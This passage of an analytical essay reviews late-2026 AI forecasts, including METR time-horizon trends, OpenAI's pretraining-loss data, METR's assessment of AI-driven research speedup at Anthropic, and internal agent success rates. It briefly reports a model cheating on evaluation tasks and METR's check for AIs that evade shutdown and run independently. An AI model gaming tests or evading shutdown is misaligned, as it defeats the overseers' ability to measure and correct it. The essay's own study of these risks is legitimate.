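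She raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Extending the 2025 pace from Opus 4.6 gives a similar figure, with 12 hours in early February growing to about 102 by the end of December. A higher starting point and a steeper slope are therefore enough to produce the new number without a new theory of progress.

METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 was not enough by itself to refute Cotra's January forecast. She had predicted that the time horizon would grow from 5 hours to 24 in a year, which implies just under 6 hours in early February. That is above 5.3 hours, the lower bound of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra changed her mind mainly because the model had solved so many of the longest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's result later supported her revision, reaching the 80th percentile of her January forecast with more than three months of the year left.

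Her January forecast implies a doubling time of 161 days and a horizon of about 15 hours in mid-September, 1.4 doublings below Astra's 40 hours. About a quarter of a doubling came from her start date. She counted from the beginning of January although Opus 4.5 had come out in November, a mistake she noticed while writing the March post. Another tenth of a doubling came from her starting horizon, which was below the 5.3 hours measured for Opus 4.5 on METR's new suite. The remaining 1.1 doublings, about three quarters of the error, came from forecasting too slow a doubling rate.

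Cotra's predictions about particular tasks have also somewhat underestimated AI progress. In August she reviewed ten of them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video and logistics. She warned that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

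The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

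The horizon would have to double every 216 days to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, a slower rate than the average since 2019. If it doubled every 131 days, it would reach nearly 6 hours. The longer-term forecasts are even further from the trend. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by August 2027. Most of the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply or given METR's curve little weight.

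Such panels have made low forecasts before. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites a 2025 paper from the institute, which found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Beliefs about the distant future may influence these forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts for 2025.

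Other forecasters accepted the faster trend but expected it to end. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly. That reasoning is sensible, and the forecast still has a year to run, but there is no sign of the slowdown so far. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was about 3.6 months.

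### Which part of the past to extend

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) tested the trend on models not used to fit it. Malo, Yu and Qiu fitted a line to the horizons of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, then compared it with METR's results for eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than the line implied, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 129-day doubling time they estimate for the whole period since 2023.

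A forecaster at the end of 2024 could have used only the last two years of data and still been badly wrong. Those years included a long period of slow progress after GPT-4, and the trend line averaged it with the faster progress that followed.

The same comparison is possible for someone starting from Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and using the rates METR had published by the end of January 2026:

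| Doubling time | Models and suite used | Horizon expected in mid-September 2026 | Date expected for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 15 hours | June 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new suite | 25 hours | December 2026 |
| 109 days | Since 2024, original suite | 35 hours | October 2026 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new suite | 53 hours | August 2026 |

Astra was at about 40 hours in September, and both rates based on models since 2024 predicted this to within five or six weeks. The 131-day rate, based on models since 2023, was almost three months slow, and the 196-day rate, based on models since 2019, was nine months slow. The 40-hour figure is very rough, so it is uncertain which rate did best. If the true figure was between 20 and 30 hours, the 131-day rate did best, and if it was below 20, the 196-day rate did.

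The forecast date also depends on where the extrapolation starts. Malo and colleagues start from the fitted line, whereas the table starts from the newest model's score. With data since 2023, both methods give December 2026 for a working week, because Opus 4.5 lay close to the line. With data since 2019, Malo and colleagues get November 2027, five months later than the table, because recent models lie well above the long-run line. A forecast from that line starts too low and then rises too slowly.

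A forecaster who followed the most recent slope would therefore have done better in both years. But a short window will give better forecasts while progress is speeding up and overshoot when it slows. Estimates from short windows are also noisy. Greenblatt's figure for 2025 was about 135 days in August, but about three and a half months for the full year. And a forecaster who extrapolated from the seven months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 would have predicted a slowdown just before Opus 4.5.

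Since the middle of 2025, almost every forecast of time horizons for a specific date has been too low, though by varying amounts. This was true whether the forecast came from an average over many years, a panel of experts or an argument about limits on reinforcement learning.

### METR's projections as a safety argument

METR has also used the curve to argue that a company's next models would be unlikely to pose certain dangers. This is a harder use of a forecast, because it depends more on the highest plausible time horizon than on the most likely one.

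In its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR considered whether AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or might obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people while evading attempts to shut it down. METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to bring about either. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than that from o3 to GPT-5, which is about half a doubling of the time horizon. The assurance therefore covered a certain amount of progress, however long that took. METR later acknowledged that this was circular, since a company that made a bigger advance would have left the range that the assessment covered.

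When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used a fixed period of six months. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes and then calculated a worst case:

1. Redraw the tasks and runs at random many times. For each redraw, estimate the new model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past years.
2. Date the model 60 days earlier than its release, in case OpenAI already had something equally capable in-house.
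3. Extend each redraw forward at its own growth rate.
4. For every future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the results.

This gave a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would not be enough for either danger. A tenfold speedup would require nearly full automation with very little human checking, and agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents with a horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at jobs such as rebuilding an old video game by interacting with it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects of about that length.

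METR acknowledged that the argument assumed no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computation, and that it relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified. METR also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

The gap between 13 hours and 25 minutes and 20 hours is 0.58 of a doubling, or about two and a half months at 131 days per doubling. Ordinary uncertainty about the starting level is at least as large. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and had found faults in seven tasks. Counting successful cheating as success and dropping the faulty tasks would have raised the horizon from 2 hours and 42 minutes to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, almost a full doubling. METR had good reason not to count cheating, and said that even the higher figure was far from concerning.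 But two months later, its new task suite raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, and the same correction would raise the worst case to 20 hours and 48 minutes.

On the scores available, OpenAI's models stayed within the projection. The website Aigazine reports that METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart in February 2026 at roughly 6.5 hours, about half the worst case for April. Anthropic's models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February. For Mythos Preview, released in April, METR's data file has 17.4 hours, according to Malo and colleagues, with a confidence interval extending to 55 hours, although METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. METR had made no projection for Anthropic, so these scores do not count against its forecast. But a regulator who had applied OpenAI's worst case to the whole industry would have seen Mythos Preview exceed it in April,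 the month for which METR had calculated it.

Using the trend to argue that automation is not close becomes less convincing as the horizon grows, even if the trend continues unchanged. In November 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, one of Cotra's colleagues used the trend to argue that full automation of AI research would not happen soon. By March 2026, Cotra thought that argument would be much shakier, and she no longer knew of any solid trend that ruled out automation in the near future. She put the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10 percent.

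## Faster progress at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Forecasts like Cotra's and METR's extend a measured pace into the future, so they are too low if AI companies start improving their models faster. In November 2026, two sets of company data suggested that this had already happened. OpenAI published a record of how well its pretrained models predict text, which shows much faster improvement since early 2026 than before. METR published an assessment of Anthropic, based on internal data, and estimated that the company had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. Researchers disagree about the causes, which matter because some would soon wear off and others would not.

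### What pretraining loss measures

A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how engineers turn these probabilities into a loss. They take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each one, and average the results:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

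Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so progress on the predictor is the thing to track. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

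Since about 2020, researchers have described the way loss falls with training computation *C* by scaling laws of this form:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks by the same percentage each time computation grows by the same factor. If the removable part is 0.50 and a tenfold increase in computation removes a tenth of it, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05, the second by 0.045 and the third by about 0.04. A company that increases its computation by the same factor every year should therefore see its loss fall by less each year. Better data and algorithms act like extra computation, so steady progress in methods doesn't change the shape of the curve. If the loss falls by more each year instead, growth in computation or progress in methods has sped up a great deal.

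### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured 13 of its pretrained models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the right token had been rising by about 2 percent a year and then rose at a rate of 17 percent a year. Other ways of fitting the trend make the new slope four to ten times as steep as the old one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

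The slow decline in loss before 2026 is as odd as the fast decline after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how quickly effective computation, meaning real computation multiplied by the gains from better methods, would have to grow to make the loss fall 7.1 times faster. If OpenAI's effective computation had grown fourfold a year before 2026, it would then have had to grow about 19,000-fold a year. If it had grown by only half each year, 18-fold a year would be enough. The second case is much easier to believe, and it implies that OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled before 2026.

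The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers this the best explanation so far. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use the computing power it had accumulated. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

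GPT-4.5 supports gw's explanation. This unusually large model from early 2025 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026, so some of the fall since February only returned OpenAI to a loss it had reached a year earlier. A backlog will eventually run out, so if gw is right, the loss should soon start to fall more slowly. The fall hadn't slowed by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model, which METR left out of its fit, had a lower loss than any released one.

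There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. If the new method splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises 11 percent even though the model predicts the code as a whole just as well. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

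### A break in the loss but not in the benchmarks

Neither Epoch AI's ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar broad measure that Kinniment and colleagues describe in their November update, shows a trend break in early 2026. If lower loss means a more capable model, benchmark scores should have started rising faster then too.

Part of the reason is that loss barely reflects the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI and almost no change in loss. Lorica's example is GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This explains why benchmark scores kept rising in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, but not why they didn't rise faster once the loss began to drop.

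Three METR researchers proposed an answer on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model can get better at this without any change in its loss, and both the ECI and the MCI allow models to write at length. The balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

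An example with invented numbers shows how this could keep an index rising in a straight line. Suppose the index rose 15 points in 2025, with 13 from better use of output and 2 from better pretraining. Suppose it rose another 15 points in 2026, with 5 from better use of output and 10 from better pretraining. Pretraining's contribution would have grown fivefold, but the index would have risen by the same amount each year.

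If the hypothesis is right, it is one of the better pieces of evidence for the trend argument. One source of progress would have slowed and another taken its place, as the argument's third premise says happens. But nothing guarantees that two sources will keep offsetting each other so closely. The hypothesis also implies that models improved unusually fast in 2026 on tests that tightly limit what they can write, which researchers could check.

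Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. If gw's explanation is right, we would expect a smaller bend at the company that had not stalled. But a backlog at OpenAI can't have sped up Anthropic, so if the bend in Anthropic's curve is real, it must have a different cause.

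### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not test any unreleased models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

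The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability θ, each benchmark gets a difficulty δ and a steepness *a*, and the expected score is

σ(*a* × (θ − δ))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A statistical program finds the values that best match all the known results, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and notes that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks.

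Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

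The confidence interval for the AECI figure understates how uncertain it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

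METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026, about 80 percent of the speedup came from AI helping with AI research. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, then without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

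Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help other developers go faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa adds that people inside the company disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

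### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. She had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate depends on three assumptions.

The first is that a model's capabilities depend on effective computation, and that AI speeds up only the improvement of methods. Effective computation is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2 + *r* times as fast as before for the total to grow twice as fast, where *r* is the old growth rate of computation divided by the old growth rate from methods. Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, which implies an *r* between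 0.5 and 1. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her second assumption is about what research needs. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computation as well as labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

rate of discovery = *k* × √(labor × computation for experiments)

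If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling discovery takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the company needs more and more labor to keep up the new pace. She thinks that after several months, labor may have to increase around tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

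Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the number comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. Here is the same calculation for the low, middle and high ends of METR's range, with *r* between 0.5 and 1 and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

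| Overall pace | Pace of improvement in methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The result also depends on the equal weights. If discovery depends on labor to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold gain takes 3.7 times as much labor instead of 6.3. If the power is 0.3, it takes 21 times as much. Cotra herself says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the speedup, which is the part of METR's assessment that outsiders can least check.

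### Other explanations for Anthropic's speedup

In a November 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's speedup is the same one OpenAI had in 2024, a year later. Each company has roughly doubled its pace only once. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. It is usually attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which could also explain Anthropic's.

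METR's account of late 2025 is consistent with this, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large part then. The accounts differ on 2026. A switch to large-scale reinforcement learning can raise the pace for a while, but METR judges that something else, mostly AI, is keeping it high. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the redacted evidence.

Another possible explanation for the steeper trend is a single large jump from Anthropic's Mythos models, a new and more capable line that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026, but this is hard to defend on its own. Such a jump would make a line fitted through the scores before and after it look steeper even if the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of public models alone could support this explanation. (RSI stands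 for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) But newer internal models, whose scores METR saw, have continued along the steeper line.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope fits better. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace matches the data quite well. On this view, Anthropic's pace was perhaps 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. The error bars are wide, and dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed internal models belong to the Mythos family. dprkay also lists hiring as a possible factor, which two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted had mentioned.

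With only a year of data, it is hard to tell a single jump from a steeper slope. METR's fit has AECI rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. After one year, either a single jump of 14 points or the steeper slope would put Anthropic 14 points ahead of the old trend. After two years, the lead would still be 14 points with the jump but 28 with the steeper slope.

### When better models speed up research

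For a forecaster, AI's contribution to research differs from the other explanations because it can compound. A backlog runs out, and a company can switch to large-scale reinforcement learning only once. But if better models speed up the work that produces the next models, the slope of the trend depends on how capable the company's models already are.

Suppose each 15-point gain on the index multiplies the company's research output by *u* and makes the next 15 points take *d* times as much work. The next gain then takes *d*/*u* times as long as the last one. If *u* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, each gain takes 80 percent as long as the one before, so a gain that takes 12 months is followed by gains that take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If *d* is also 1.5, the trend stays straight, and if *d* is 1.8, it slows down. The past slope is little help in forecasting which case comes next, because *u* was close to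 1 while AI contributed little.

Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains, is less sure. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback into three links: higher scores on the index bring more research labor, more labor brings more total research effort, and more effort brings higher scores. He now considers the first link much stronger than he used to. On the second, he argues that Anthropic has already doubled its pace without a faster supply of computation, so computation can't be a strict bottleneck. A shortage could still slow research later, and some algorithms may only work at larger scales. He considers the third link slightly stronger than before.

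Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should revise their view of the third link more, because progress must then have come more easily than expected. He concludes that the feedback could still turn out either way.

Pretraining may be one of the easier areas for AI to speed up. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Many improvements in data come from trying different choices to see which works best, and automated researchers could do a lot of that. But Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for the much larger models that companies train.

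Forecasters have had trouble predicting how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, Mowshowitz reports, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's estimate also rose quickly. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and about six weeks later METR put it at about 2.

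Outsiders also learned of both breaks late. METR dates the change at Anthropic to October 2025, thirteen months before it published its assessment. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can tell a new slope from noise until several more models exist. But Anthropic knew more than it published. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

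OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the public found out on 22 November. The time horizon would have doubled twice in those nine months at the rate METR had calculated in January for models released since 2023.

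## Benchmark task lengths compared with work inside AI companies

METR's curve and the capability indexes come from tests, but regulators care about what agents can do in real work. If ability on real work rises in step with test results, a steady curve gives useful warning even though the test tasks are tidier than real ones. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had little data to check this. Then OpenAI and Google published figures on how their own staff use agents, and a critic used them to argue that METR's chart exaggerates what agents can do by a factor of more than 30.

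### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company calculates success rates from sessions with these agents. An AI classifier judges whether the agent did what the researcher had asked. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and it leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

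In that report OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the sequel's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks monitoring training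 runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which jobs they delegate to agents. The figures overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, but understate it if they started handing over harder jobs of the same length.

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones, so the two are one doubling apart. A line through the two success rates then gives the lengths at which agents would succeed 50 and 80 percent of the time:

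| Month | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. But the 80 percent horizon is much less certain, because no success rate in the data is near 80 percent. If agents had completed 30 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the 50 percent horizon would hardly change, at 2 hours 24 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes.

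### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR had not measured most of the recent models, so he converted their ECI scores into time horizons. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about AI's current abilities and their future growth, and that the gap is widening every month.

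He also makes a more dramatic comparison with the frontier as a whole, for which he reconstructs an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable.

His figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in April, so reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken a doubling about every seven weeks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 8 hours, or about 40 times OpenAI's internal figure, instead of 133 times.

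The 33-fold ratio is easier to believe. Multiplying it by 12 minutes gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours. Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon was 5.6 times its 80 percent horizon. If the same is true of Astra, its 80 percent horizon is about 7 hours, which is close to the 6.6 hours.

### Different tasks, judges and clocks

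A gap remains between the benchmark task lengths and those at OpenAI, but the two measurements have almost nothing in common except their unit. METR writes self-contained tasks that a program can score, whereas OpenAI's researchers ask agents for whatever they need that day. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Benchmarks therefore favor work on which their developers already expected progress.

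The same note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of nearly two hours on METR's suite but about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. A 33-fold difference between two kinds of work is therefore not unusual, and OpenAI's own tasks may vary as much. At October's slope, the gap between success rates of 79 and 25 percent corresponds to about five doublings of task length, a factor of nearly 40, although some of the gap may arise because monitoring jobs are shorter.

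Success rates also depend on how the work is judged, as an older experiment shows. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, roughly what its one-hour benchmark horizon would suggest. Reviewers then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. Even the four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own and needed an estimated 26 minutes of human repair on average. The sample was tiny, and the model is long out of date.

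OpenAI's count of unaided successes is also strict because researchers often correct an agent as soon as they see it going wrong, and the task then counts as a failure even if the agent would have recovered. METR leaves its agents alone until they finish. Some real requests are also impossible, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, and Naam lists this among the objections he has received. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite.

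The human times may not be comparable either, because METR's contractors know less about their projects than OpenAI's employees know about theirs. But this difference probably explains only a modest part of the gap, since the systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested in METR's human times changed the horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

The choice of an 80 percent success threshold matters much more. At 50 percent success, Astra's 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, so the gap shrinks by almost half. The internal 80 percent horizons also fall within the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. If the same pattern holds for OpenAI's tasks, agents only slightly more reliable than today's would have an 80 percent horizon two or three times as long.

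METR's 80 percent horizons may also be too long. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they overstate ability roughly tenfold, because tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Correcting for this would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 3. A tenfold correction may be too large, though, because METR fits each agent's curve to hard and easy tasks together, which already makes the curve flatter.

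### When the size of the gap matters

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would do at work in eighteen months what they do on METR's suite today. A regulator could still use the curve by adding eighteen months to every date.

Naam says the gap is growing, and the 50 percent figures support this. GPT-5.3-Codex had a benchmark horizon of about 6.5 hours in February, roughly 8 times the internal figure for March. For Astra, the ratio is 18. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If benchmark horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and internal ones every five, the ratio will nearly double each year. Agents at OpenAI would then reach a horizon of one working week, at 50 percent success, in mid-2028. They would reach it around the start of 2028 if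 their internal horizons grew at METR's pace.

The 50 percent figures thus support a slower trend at OpenAI, but not the near standstill in the 80 percent column. The company's staff also value the agents more than the 80 percent horizon would suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who can start many attempts cheaply doesn't need an agent that succeeds four times in five, and neither does an attacker, unless failed attempts are expensive or give the attacker away.

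Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimated share rose much faster, from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The Rundown AI notes that some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself. Over roughly the same months, the measured ability of agents at AI companies barely improved, more than doubled or rose more than twenty-fold, depending on how much help and failure the measure allows.

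### Work that only people can judge

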